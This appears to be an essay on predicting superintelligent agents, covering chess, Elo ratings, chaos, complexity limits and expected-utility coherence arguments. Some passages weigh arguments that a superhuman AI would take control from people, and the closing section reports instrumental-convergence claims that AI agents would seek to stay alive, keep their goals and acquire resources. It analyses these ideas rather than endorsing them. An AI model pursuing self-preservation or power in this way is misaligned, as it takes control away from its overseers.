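A modeller may not need to hold all the parts of a system in mind to predict its behaviour. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. The only way to learn the exact future of some automata is to run them, but Israeli and Goldenfeld found that they could predict the large-scale behaviour of some of these while ignoring the small details. Yudkowsky himself said he might bet that the behaviour of superintelligences, as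 far as humans could observe it, would follow a few simple rules.

### Knowledge nobody has yet

Without the agent's program, a modeller has to rely on what he knows about the agent and the world, and the agent may act on something nobody has discovered yet. The philosopher Karl Popper used a similar point in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) to argue that nobody can predict the future course of history. He reasoned that history depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, and that nobody can predict what they will only discover later, because working out the content of a discovery means making it now. Popper thought that neither scientists nor calculating machines could predict their own future results.

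People can still predict a good deal. Popper meant the argument to cover only developments that depend on new knowledge, so it gives no reason to doubt a forecast about an agent acting on facts everyone already has. One mind can also predict another's discoveries, as a teacher does when she knows what her pupils will work out next week. This rarely helps someone predict a superior agent, because he is in the pupil's position. But he may be able to predict that a discovery will come without knowing what it will be. In 2025, someone could reasonably have expected AI to settle a famous mathematical problem before long, but they could not have written down the proof without finding it themselves.

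Arbital calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* if people can't foresee all the strategies it might use. In the weak form, they would have recognised the strategy as a good one if someone had suggested it. For example, the owners of an eleventh-century house may not have thought of cooling it by running cold river water over its surfaces, but they could see why that should work. In the strong form, the strategy relies on facts people don't know, so they wouldn't recognise it as a good one even if they saw it in advance. The same owners wouldn't see that a sketch of an air conditioner showed a way to cool the house, because they don't know that compressing a gas heats it and letting it expand cools it. They could learn, though, if someone explained the machine or switched it on.

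Weak and strong uncontainability cause different problems for the superior-agent argument. If an agent is only weakly uncontainable, the modeller can't predict what it will do, but he can still trust his judgement of the plans he does consider. If it is strongly uncontainable, he may reject the right plan as foolish. An eleventh-century modeller who saw a sketch of an air conditioner might reject it because he thinks a superior agent would know that a metal box full of pipes can't cool a house.

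Yampolskiy quotes Arbital's suggestion that the strong form is more likely in domains that are rich and only partly understood, such as human psychology, where people keep finding surprising ways to influence one another. It is less likely where we know the rules well. For instance, we can be fairly confident that no agent will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemicals.

### Limits on every agent

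A modeller can rule something out without predicting any of the agent's actions, as the lead example shows. Michael Nielsen recommended this approach in 1998, with the speed of light as one of his examples. According to special relativity, anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send messages into the past, and there is no evidence that anyone can. So if a superintelligence sent a question to the nearest star, a little over four light years away, it would have to wait more than eight years for an answer.

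Another of his examples is the 1982 proof that no device can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. The proof used only basic facts of quantum mechanics that had been known since the 1920s, so for more than fifty years nobody had noticed a limit that followed from a theory they already had. There may well be other such limits.

These limits are only as reliable as the physics behind them, and Arbital challenges the assumption that we are the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. Yampolskiy notes a little separate evidence against faster-than-light travel, since if it were possible, it would be harder to explain why no aliens have reached us.

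Mathematical limits don't depend on physics in this way. Nielsen's example was a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, in which the task is to find the output of an enormous network of logic gates from a short description of it. Computer scientists have proved that no deterministic algorithm (one that uses no randomness) can solve it efficiently as the descriptions get longer. Nielsen wrote that quantum computers had also been proved unable to solve it efficiently, but in 1998 nobody had proved this, though it was plausible.

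Chaos also limits what any agent can predict. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates how quickly this happens for a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks, each with radius $R=2$ cm and at least $L=5$ cm apart. If the ball is off course by a small distance $d$, it hits the curved disk at a slightly different angle, off by at least $d/R$. The bounce doubles this error in angle, and by the time the ball has travelled to the next disk it is off course by at least

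$$L\cdot\frac{2d}{R}=5d.$$

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. An initial error the width of an atom, about $10^{-10}$ m, grows after 12 bounces to $5^{12}\times 10^{-10}$ m, or 2.4 cm. That's more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the centre might miss the disk. Better instruments help very little, because measuring the starting position five times as precisely lets us predict only one more bounce, and quantum mechanics prevents us from measuring it much more finely than the width of an atom.

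Heninger and Johnson (2023) give weather as a more familiar example in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. More than about ten days ahead, detailed forecasts are less accurate than the usual weather for that time of year. This suggests that the statistics of a chaotic system can remain predictable after its exact state has become unpredictable. In some systems, though, the statistics change unpredictably too.

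Heninger then argues that if you can't predict what will happen, you can't plan a strategy that consistently works well. This doesn't follow, as his own account of professional pinball shows. The professionals catch the ball with the flippers, aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to them, and repeat. They don't need to know where the ball will be a hundred bounces later, because errors don't build up if a player can correct the ball's course after every bounce.

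An agent can often steer a system it can't forecast, as long as it can keep observing the system and acting on it quickly enough. Chaos is a much greater obstacle to an agent that can act only once. It is a good reason to doubt a scenario in which a superintelligence releases a butterfly in March to cause a particular storm in June, but a weaker reason to doubt that a superintelligence could manipulate people. Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain might make manipulation harder by making some human behaviour inherently unpredictable, though they say the question is unsettled. Human manipulators already manage without long-range forecasts by watching how the other person reacts to what they say and adjusting.

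### Limits people only believed in

In computer science, many of the limits people cite are conjectures. One of the best known concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether $n$ variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each of the form "at least one of these three things holds". Trying every combination takes about $2^n$ steps, which is more than $10^{30}$ for a hundred variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that no algorithm could do fundamentally better, meaning that there is some constant $c>0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$.

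Computer scientists used the hypothesis, and a stronger version of it, to argue that many other problems were hard too. Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that nobody could be completely confident in such assumptions, including the stronger version, but that computer scientists probably wouldn't disprove them soon.

In October 2026 OpenAI refuted both versions. Fortnow gives the details in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, the new algorithm takes time

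$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

As $n$ grows, this exponent becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of $n$, which the hypothesis had ruled out. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, which an internal Claude model found. These refutations removed the support for results that had assumed the hypothesis, such as the claim that finding the largest group of mutual acquaintances in a network takes exponential time.

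Someone who predicted in 2025 that even a superintelligence couldn't solve 3-SAT in less than exponential time would have been wrong, but this algorithm doesn't contradict the narrower prediction that no such method would help with a formula anyone could write down. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. The observable universe contains only about $2^{266}$ atoms. Fortnow expects that no version of the algorithm will beat the methods people already use in practice. Those methods solve many large problems quickly, which the exponential time hypothesis allowed for because it was only about the hardest cases.

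The refutation is also a good example of weak uncontainability. Nobody had found one in 27 years, but once this one appeared, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali understood the idea well enough to post simpler proofs of their own within days.

Gasarch gave his reasons for believing in similar limits in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), using notes he had written about two years earlier. People thought no algorithm could find three numbers that add up to zero in a list of $n$ numbers in much less than $n^2$ steps. His main reason for believing this was that many people had tried and failed to find one, which he called worth noting but "not mathematical evidence". He had a better reason for P versus NP, because a fast algorithm for one of the hard problems would give a fast algorithm for all of them.

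When many clever people have failed to solve a problem, that is decent evidence that the next clever person will fail too. It is much weaker evidence that an agent more capable than any of them will fail, because it shows only that none of them found a way. Fortnow still believes that settling P versus NP will take new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. He may be right, but he also admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine that AI would be finding proofs within five years, and he says he has given up predicting what it will prove next.

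With a proof, however, we can predict a limit on what a more capable agent can do, even when a machine supplies the proof. Multiplying two $n\times n$ tables of numbers by the method taught in school takes about $n^3$ steps, and people had been lowering the exponent for decades. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) describes how OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October 2026. Gasarch expected that either someone would soon improve on this, or nobody would for a while and he would start to suspect that 2.25 was the best possible. It never occurred to him that anyone would prove it. OpenAI proved it in November for arithmetic circuits, which are computations built from operations such as addition and multiplication. A superintelligence that multiplies tables this way won't get below 2.25 either, though the proof doesn't cover other methods.

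## How can the outcome be predictable when the actions are not?

A modeller can use physical laws and proofs to predict what a superior agent won't manage to do. But someone who bets on Garry Kasparov is predicting something he *will* do, which is win, without knowing how he will do it. Arbital calls this combination *Vingean uncertainty*. As we come to think that a program is more intelligent than we are, we grow less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their outcome.

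In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky considers chess games between Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. He measures how much better someone thinks Kasparov is by the probabilities they give to a Kasparov win, a draw and a Mr. G win. Someone who knows nothing about either player might say 30%, 40% and 30%, while someone who thinks Kasparov is much better might say 70%, 25% and 5%. Neither can say where the pieces will stand at the end, but if Kasparov and Mr. G played a hundred games, the results would probably show whose probabilities were more accurate.

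### Steps that fit the destination

People often predict by starting from the present and working forwards, as an astronomer does with the planets. The passenger on the way to the airport can't do this, and doesn't need to know where the journey starts. If his friend lived on the other side of the city, every turn might be different, but he would still predict that they would reach the airport.

One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that nobody can predict a pinball's path off all the bumpers, yet everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and gravity isn't intelligent. Another reader pointed out that if you know the probability of each bounce, you can calculate that the ball will reach the bottom without considering any goal. But a weak player's probabilities for each of Kasparov's moves aren't enough to predict who will win. The player also has to know that Kasparov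 is trying to win.

The same difference appears when there is an obstacle. The ball comes to rest somewhere else if someone covers the hole, whereas the driver takes another road to the airport if someone closes the usual one.

A third reader compared Kasparov to a thermostat. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The thermostat switches the heating on or off according to how far the room is from 20°C, so it responds to whatever changes the temperature.

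So an outcome can be more predictable than the actions that lead to it even when no great intelligence is involved. But the thermostat's actions are unpredictable only because we don't know next week's weather. In chess, both players can see the whole board, and a beginner still can't predict Kasparov's moves.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital sharpens the puzzle with an imaginary machine. Suppose you are playing Deep Blue, and before each of its turns you write down a probability for every legal move. Even if you know very little chess, your forecasts can be *calibrated*, which means that things you call 5% likely happen 5% of the time. For example, if there are 20 legal moves, you can give each of them 5%.

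Now suppose someone builds RandomBlue, which picks its move by drawing at random from the probabilities you wrote down for Deep Blue. In any position, your forecast of RandomBlue's move is the same as your forecast of Deep Blue's. Yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue, and you should expect to beat RandomBlue, because you always play the move that looks best to you, while RandomBlue sometimes plays moves you think are terrible.

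This would be a contradiction if you were logically omniscient, because the moves settle the result. You could follow your probabilities for each position through every possible game and add up the chances of the games the machine wins. Since your probabilities are the same for both machines, you would get the same answer for both. Nobody can do this calculation, because there are too many games. Your confidence in Deep Blue comes instead from knowing that its move will probably be a good one, whichever move it is. You can't put this knowledge into your list of probabilities, because you don't know which moves are good.

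Arbital attributes the whole effect to our lack of logical omniscience. That is right for chess but too narrow for the drive to the airport, because the passenger lacks a map and couldn't deduce one by logic. In both cases the agent's choices depend on something the modeller doesn't know, either a street plan or an unexplored consequence of the rules.

The better you are at chess, the smaller the gap between Deep Blue and RandomBlue. A grandmaster would assign very low probabilities to blunders, so a RandomBlue that drew its moves from those probabilities would be a fairly strong player. If you could predict Deep Blue perfectly, RandomBlue would play exactly like it.

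### Surprising moves

According to Arbital, an unexpected move from Deep Blue should make you expect to do worse in the game, while an unexpected move from RandomBlue should make you expect to win sooner. Yudkowsky similarly distinguished the "creative unpredictability" of intelligence from the "noisy unpredictability" of a random number generator in a 2008 line that Yampolskiy uses as an epigraph.

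Suppose you think there is a 2% chance that giving up the queen is the best move and, for simplicity, that Deep Blue always finds the best move. Then you should think there is a 2% chance that Deep Blue will give up its queen. RandomBlue will also do it 2% of the time, but regardless of whether the move is any good. If Deep Blue gives up its queen, you learn that this was the best move and that you had misjudged the position. You learn nothing about the position from the same move by RandomBlue, so there is still a 98% chance that it was a mistake.

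Real players fall somewhere in between. Imagine one who always gives up the queen when it's right, and also does it by mistake in one out of every thousand positions where it's wrong. When this player gives up the queen, the chance that the move is best is

$$\frac{0.02}{0.02+0.98\times 0.001}\approx 95\%.$$

For a club player who makes the mistake in one position out of twenty, the figure falls to 29%. So it makes sense to assume a shocking move is brilliant only if the player blunders less often than such moves turn out to be brilliant.

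A move can also be surprising because the player chose it for a particular opponent. apriiori's *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* (2025), a blog post about chess ratings, points out that elite players study the openings their next opponent likes. They may choose a line that a chess engine rates as much as 0.3 of a pawn worse if they think the opponent won't be ready for it. Such a line can make the game harder for that opponent despite its lower rating.

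### Ten steps with five options each

A simple case shows how large the effect can be. An agent has to complete ten steps, each with five options. Only one option at each step is right, and a single wrong choice makes the agent fail. The modeller has no idea which options are right.

There are $5^{10}=9{,}765{,}625$ possible routes, and only one of them succeeds. An agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability

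$$0.2^{10}\approx 0.0000001,$$

or about one in ten million. An agent that knows the right option at every step is certain to succeed. But the modeller's forecast of each step is the same for both agents, at 20% for each option, and he thinks all 9,765,625 routes equally likely in both cases. He can be almost sure that one agent will fail and the other will succeed without being able to say anything about how their routes will differ.

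Few agents are perfect, and small errors add up over ten steps:

| Chance of choosing right at each step | Chance of getting through all ten |
|---|---|
| 20% (random) | 0.00001% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

An agent that is right 90% of the time at each step is much better than chance, but it will still probably fail to get through all ten steps. To predict success, the modeller therefore needs to know that the agent is very reliable or that it can recover from its mistakes. A driver who misses a turning, for example, can usually go round the block. If the agent in the second row got a second try at each step, with the same chance of success, it would get each step right 99% of the time and would get through all ten 90% of the time. People who object to a prediction by listing everything that would have to go right often leave out the possibility of recovery.

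### Ratings

Chess players have a formula for predicting results without predicting moves. Each player has an *Elo rating*, a number that goes up after better results than expected and down after worse ones. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, then A's expected score is

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}},$$

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Two players with equal ratings each expect 0.5. With a lead of 400 points, A expects $10/11\approx 0.91$ per game, and with a lead of 800 points, $100/101\approx 0.99$. An expected score of 0.91 doesn't have to mean that A wins 91% of the games. A could win 82% and draw the other 18%.

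Each extra 400 points in A's rating lead over B multiplies the ratio of A's expected score to B's by ten. The formula assumes that if Anna is far better than Ben, and Ben is far better than Carl, then Anna will easily beat Carl, even if they have never met. This fails in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who always chooses rock beats one who always chooses scissors, who beats one who always chooses paper, who beats the first. Ratings work in chess because the assumption mostly holds there for large differences in strength.

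Yudkowsky defends this idea in a 2025 short story, *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*. Mr. Humman, a small-town chess player, gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting International Master. Tessa, another character, tells him that this would require a rating of 2330 against the master's 2400. He replies that no single number could sum up a player like him, because different people are better at different tactics. Tessa grants that players are good at different things. But she thinks a clearly stronger player would have the better move in most of the positions likely to come up against a weaker one, and the rating summarizes all those small differences.

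A strong player can therefore have strange gaps and still win. A commenter on *Generalisation isn't actually that important* describes chess puzzles hundreds of forced moves deep, which humans can solve but which have too many branches for the computer to search. Such positions rarely come up in play, so they hardly affect the computer's results. They would matter much more if an opponent could steer the game towards them, and apriiori objects that Tessa's comparison leaves out much of the skill of reaching favourable positions. The ratings include that skill, since they are based only on results.

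The formula is less reliable when the rating gap is very large, because rare events that the formula leaves out can matter more than the difference in skill. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal puts his own rating at about 1100 and calculates that he has one chance in 24,000 of beating Magnus Carlsen, who had a rating of 2853. He adds that his real chances would depend more on whether Carlsen was drunk.

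### What the prediction needs

To predict an outcome in this way, the modeller needs to know what the agent is trying to do.

apriiori imagines a society where chess players compete to use the most interesting strategy. One of its stars lets the digits of π decide every move. This player may be dazzlingly clever, and a beginner who bet on them to win would probably lose the money. Even ordinary players often want more than one thing. In Yudkowsky's story, the master could finish Mr. Humman off quickly, but he mostly defends, so that the game lasts longer and his opponent has more time to learn. Someone who knew only that he was the stronger player could predict that he would win, but would be wrong to predict that he'd win as fast as he could.

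If nobody has told the modeller an agent's goal, he may be able to infer it from what the agent has achieved before. Arbital suggests looking for a short description that fits the results of the agent's past actions, and predicting that future results will fit it too. It also gives the example of finding a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. We might recognise the cables as an efficient way to carry power and conclude that someone very capable built the machine, without knowing what the power was for. We could then predict that the machine would go on distributing power well, but not what it would end up doing to us.

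The modeller also needs evidence that the agent is competent in the relevant domain. The friend who drives so well to his own airport might get lost in another city. Such evidence can come from how the agent works. Deep Blue's programmers could see that it searched possible continuations for good ones, so they had reason to think it would play well before it had played anyone. Newer programs are harder to inspect. The blog Windows on Theory describes modern chess systems, especially those that learn without human-designed knowledge, as largely "black boxes" even to their creators. For these systems, the best evidence is their record against other players.

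An excellent record can mislead if the opponent knows something that earlier opponents didn't. apriiori notes that one could in principle memorise a sequence of moves that beats a particular chess engine, as long as the engine always answers the same moves in the same way and doesn't play well enough to avoid losing. A beginner with such a sequence could defeat an engine that had beaten every grandmaster. Choosing at random between moves that are about equally good could protect the engine against this.

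### Matching pennies

In some contests, the weaker player can make skill irrelevant by choosing at random. In *matching pennies*, for example, two players each secretly choose heads or tails. One player, the matcher, wins if the choices are the same, and the other wins if they differ.

Suppose a superintelligence is the matcher and you decide by flipping a fair coin. If it chooses heads with probability $p$, its chance of winning is

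$$\tfrac12\,p+\tfrac12\,(1-p)=\tfrac12.$$

The $p$ cancels out, so nothing the superintelligence does can raise its chance of winning above a half. Even if it knew everything you have ever written and every game you have ever played, it would do exactly as well as a child who always chose heads. Over a hundred rounds it would win fifty on average, with about a 3% chance of winning sixty or more.

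In this game the modeller knows what the superintelligence wants, and may be sure that it's the best player in the world. The prediction that it will win still fails, because skill gives no advantage against a player who uses the coin. Skill gives no advantage against a perfect tic-tac-toe player either, but that player has learned everything there is to learn about the game, while the weaker player here only needs to learn to use the coin.

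The coin has to make every choice, though. *Why Be Random?*, a philosophical paper about when it is rational to act on the result of a random device, notes that a person who does this gives up some authority over their own action. That is why the coin works in matching pennies, since an opponent who can read your mind finds no decision there. If you try to choose randomly in your head, you will probably fall into patterns that a clever opponent can exploit. If you always choose heads, the superintelligence will soon win every round. So how much the stronger player's skill matters depends on how the weaker player plays.

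Most contests mix skill and luck, and playing more rounds favours the more skilled player. A player with a 52% chance of winning each round has about an 89% chance of winning more than half of 1,000 rounds.

### From Stockfish to the world

Yudkowsky and Soares restate the argument with the chess engine Stockfish 17 in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They then extend it to AIs that act in the real world. They write that as these AIs get smarter, it becomes harder to predict exactly what they will do, but easier to predict that they will reach "whatever destination they were steering toward".

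Adler describes easy calls as predictions about where a system will end up whatever path it takes, such as that an ice cube will melt in a cup of water or that Stockfish will win at chess. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's easy call is that if people build superhuman AI, they will by default lose control of it.

These two predictions are easy for different reasons. The ice cube is like the pinball, because nearly all the ways its molecules might move end with the ice melted. Very few ways of moving chess pieces beat a decent opponent, and we expect a win only because Stockfish searches for one. The prediction that a superintelligence will achieve its goals is like the one about Stockfish. The prediction that those goals will be bad for us has to be more like the one about the ice cube, because it requires an argument that most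 of the goals such a machine might have would turn out badly. Chess can't support that argument, since we know Stockfish's goal in advance.

Even the claim that the machine would achieve its goals is open to doubt, because the world isn't much like chess. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* points out that chess has simple rules and no hidden information, so better algorithms and more computing power can always make a program stronger. In tasks such as inventing a technology or running an organisation, knowledge matters at least as much, and knowledge of one subject can't replace knowledge of another. The article concludes that we will get many AIs with different strengths, and that none will be able to take over the world. This conclusion looks weaker now that a single model can translate documents, write software and prove theorems. But the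 point about knowledge still holds, because Stockfish starts every game with all the rules and the position of every piece, whereas an agent in the world has to learn many things first, and some of them take time to learn however intelligent it is.

The programmer geohot (2023), in *there is no hard takeoff*, adds that the rules of Go are fixed and don't let players build computers within the game. A Go program only has to model its opponent's play, but a program that trades shares has to allow for all the other programs trading the same shares. Geohot argues that it would dominate the market only if it had more computing power than everyone else combined. That seems too strict, since a trader with better ideas can beat rivals who have more computers. Still, the Elo formula also bases its prediction on the agent's lead over its opposition. If the opposition includes machines almost as good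 as the agent, we can't predict that the agent will win just because it is far ahead of humans, though this is reassuring only if some of those machines are on our side.

There is also no record of a superintelligence trying to get its way in the world, whereas Stockfish has played a vast number of games. People do make confident predictions about contests that have never taken place. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* imagines all the world's chess grandmasters working together against the program AlphaZero, with a whole day for each move, and the writer would bet their life savings on AlphaZero. That bet seems reasonable because the match is still chess, and AlphaZero has played a lot of chess. A struggle over the future of the world is much further from anything on record.

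Yudkowsky and Soares answer some of this in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, another page on the book's website. They agree that intelligence isn't a single quantity, that more of it doesn't always bring more power, and that progress can run into bottlenecks and plateaus. But they see no reason why these should appear close to the human level. In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, Tessa replies more bluntly that if reality were too complicated for one mind to be smarter than another, humans wouldn't be smarter than squirrels.

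These are good replies to anyone who thinks that humans are about as capable as a mind can be. But they don't show that a superintelligence's victory is as easy to predict as Stockfish's. For that, the superintelligence's advantage would have to be large compared with luck and with whatever advantages its opponents start with. Less capable agents do sometimes win, as squirrels regularly do against people who own bird feeders. Yudkowsky's own story contains a similar concession, when the master tells Mr. Humman that there must be many things Mr. Humman could teach him, though none about chess, because the possibilities of chess are "not as wide as the Earth".

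The size of the world could also favour the machine. A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* argues that a game with more possible states and actions leaves more room for intelligence, and that the world has vastly more of both than chess. On this view, humans are like a four-year-old who is playing a third game of chess and still keeps forgetting the rules. That may be right, but the number of possibilities isn't enough to show it, since a lottery with a billion tickets has no more room for skill than one with ten.

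The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* argues instead that many problems have no solution much better than the ones humans already use, and that luck or a small asymmetry often lets an ordinary human beat a superintelligence. This is surely true of some problems, such as matching pennies. But an agent that can choose its contests can avoid those and look for ones where skill matters, or ones it can repeat until a small advantage is enough. The objection is strongest when the agent can't choose, such as when it gets only one attempt against opponents who have already prepared for it.

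## What does the model of an ideal reasoner predict?

Someone who bets on Kasparov relies on his record. A superior agent that doesn't exist yet has no record, so people have tried to predict its behavior from theory. They describe an ideal reasoner, whose preferences are perfectly consistent, and argue that any very capable agent would have to behave much like it.

### Four axioms and a theorem

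The usual model comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in the 1940s. It deals with choices between *prospects*, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. For example, leaving your umbrella at home might give you a 20% chance of staying dry and an 80% chance of getting wet. Bales sets out four axioms about an agent's preferences between prospects:

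1. *Completeness*. Given any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. *Transitivity*. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
3. *Continuity*. If it prefers A to B and B to C, then it will give up B for a gamble between A and C if the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B if the chance of C is high enough.
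4. *Independence*. If it prefers A to B, then it also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the other 70% is the same in both cases. The same goes for any other probability above zero.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent satisfies all four, we can give each outcome a number, its *utility*, such that the agent always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility. The agent needn't calculate anything or know that the numbers exist.

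Suppose Maya prefers going to the seaside to going to the mountains, and prefers the mountains to staying at home. The scale of utility is arbitrary, so we can set the seaside at 1 and home at 0. We then find the gamble between seaside and home that she likes exactly as much as a guaranteed trip to the mountains. If that gamble is a 70% chance of the seaside and a 30% chance of home, the mountains have a utility of 0.7.

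We can now predict choices we haven't seen Maya make. Suppose we offer her either a 50% chance of the mountains or a 40% chance of the seaside, and she stays home otherwise. The expected utilities are 0.35 and 0.40, so she'll take the chance of the seaside. If an agent obeys the axioms, we can therefore predict many of its choices from a few observed ones, but we couldn't have learned from the axioms alone that Maya likes the sea.

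### A money pump

Why expect a capable agent to obey them? The usual answer is that breaking them costs money.

Suppose a collector prefers painting A to painting B, B to C, and C to A, which violates transitivity. He'll pay £10 to swap any painting for one he prefers. He starts with C and £100. A dealer gives him B in exchange for C and £10, then A for B and £10, then C for A and £10. The collector now has the painting he started with and £70. After nine swaps he has C and £10, when he could have kept C and £100 by refusing every offer.

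This is a *money pump*. It works on this collector partly because he doesn't look ahead. If he knew the dealer would make three offers, he could stop once he had B. Philosophers have therefore designed subtler pumps that also work on people who foresee every offer. According to Bales, who draws on a 2022 book by Johan Gustafsson, there are such arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence.

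The AI researcher Steve Omohundro suggested in 2008 that this could help us predict advanced AI, and Yudkowsky later developed the idea. According to the argument, an agent that breaks the axioms can always fall victim to a series of trades that guarantees it loses something it values, and a very capable agent wouldn't let that happen. It would therefore satisfy the axioms and behave as if it were maximising expected utility.

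### Must an inconsistent agent lose?

The theorem shows that preferences satisfying the axioms can be represented by a utility function. It doesn't show that violating the axioms leads to losses, so anyone who thinks it does needs a separate money-pump argument for each axiom.

Nobody has an argument that violating continuity guarantees a loss. An agent that violates this axiom might pay a penny to avoid a risk of some terrible outcome, whether that risk is 10%, 0.0001% or smaller still. That is odd, but the agent gets a little safety for each penny. Bales points out that an AI might behave like this if it thought the suffering of infinitely many people was infinitely bad. He suggests that modellers could still assume continuity for simplicity, as long as they remember it's an assumption.

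Completeness is more controversial. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, whose argument Bales reports but doubts, denies that any money pump argument for it succeeds for artificial agents. Suppose an agent can't compare a flat in Paris with a flat in Rome. It isn't indifferent between them, because adding £1,000 to either flat wouldn't make the agent prefer it. The agent owns the Paris flat and has £1,000. A dealer offers the Rome flat in exchange for both, and the agent, having no preference, accepts. The dealer then offers the Paris flat in exchange for the Rome one, and the agent accepts again, so it ends up with its original flat but without the £1,000.

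But the agent didn't have to accept both offers. It could follow a rule of never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. Since it turned down the Paris flat with £1,000, it would then refuse the Paris flat without the money. An agent that follows this rule keeps its incomplete preferences, and the dealer can't money-pump it.

One can reply, correctly, that an agent like this looks from the outside as if it had complete preferences. Once it has moved to Rome, it acts as if it had always liked Rome at least as much as Paris and £1,000. But this doesn't help a modeller much if he wanted to know whether the agent would move to Rome, because the agent had no preference from which he could have predicted the move.

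### Would a capable agent bother?

Bales also doubts that very capable agents will always avoid being exploitable. Companies face intense competition, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce preferences like the collector's. If Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, then the board's preferences are circular even though each member's are consistent. Boards keep voting anyway, presumably because rivals rarely find a way to exploit this or because the benefits of voting outweigh the risk.

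An agent with inconsistent preferences loses nothing by them if nobody exploits them. To exploit them through trade, someone has to know what the preferences are, want to profit from them and have the right goods to trade. Most swindlers lie instead, which works just as well on people with consistent preferences.

Consistency takes a lot of effort. Nobody knows a feasible way for an agent that describes the world in fine detail to maximise expected utility exactly in every situation. Instead of removing inconsistencies, an agent or its makers could put that effort into something more useful, such as learning more about the stock market. An agent with circular preferences may not even want a consistent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it builds a successor that prefers A to C, the successor will pay to swap C for A, which the original agent considers a change for the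 worse.

Bales concludes that the disadvantages of complete immunity probably outweigh the benefits. Still, he thinks the pressure to make AI competent will push it closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations it faces often or where people are likely to exploit it.

This weaker claim is often enough for a modeller. For example, a dealer might plan to make a living by selling a superior agent the same three paintings over and over. If the agent cares about the money, we can predict from the superior-agent argument that the plan will fail. The argument requires only that the agent avoid the mistakes the dealer can see, not that it be consistent about everything.

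### Any behaviour will fit

Shah argues in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that even if a very capable agent maximises expected utility, this doesn't show that it is pursuing goals in any ordinary sense, because all behaviour maximises some utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that such a function can be constructed by giving the exact history of everything the agent does a higher utility than any other history. For example, a robot that spends its whole life bumping into a wall is a perfect maximiser if bumping into the wall in exactly that way has a utility of 1 and everything else has a utility of 0.

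The collector could also be a perfect maximiser, if he enjoys swapping paintings and the nine swaps were worth at least £90 to him. We called the £90 a loss because we assumed that he cared about his paintings and his money, and not about how he came to have them. So even a money pump depends on an assumption about what the agent wants.

Shah is right about this, and making the agent more capable doesn't solve the problem. It helps to assume that the agent's goals concern a few recognisable things in the world, such as money or paperclips, rather than whole histories. If a machine cares only about how many paperclips exist at the end of the year, we can predict that it won't give away wire in a series of trades that otherwise leaves it where it began.

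Grace (2021) notes that the AI researcher Richard Ngo agrees with Shah. She disagrees with both, arguing in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that the money-pump arguments at least create a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. This seems plausible for an agent that already wants things in the world, because it has a reason to stop when it notices that it's paying for nothing, whereas the robot at the wall has no such reason. So the pressure should make agents with goals pursue them more consistently, but it's less clear that it would give goals to a machine that had none.

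### When the goal is unknown

A modeller who doesn't know what an agent ultimately wants can still appeal to instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, who might want to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, put the Nike logo on the moon, or make paperclips. These goals have almost nothing in common, but money would help with all three, since it could buy computers and electricity for the calculation, rockets and paint for the logo, and wire for the paperclips. Being switched off would also make any of these goals harder for Sia to achieve.

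Omohundro proposed this idea in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in 2012. Bostrom's list of shared means includes staying alive, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He argued that these would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents would therefore probably pursue them.

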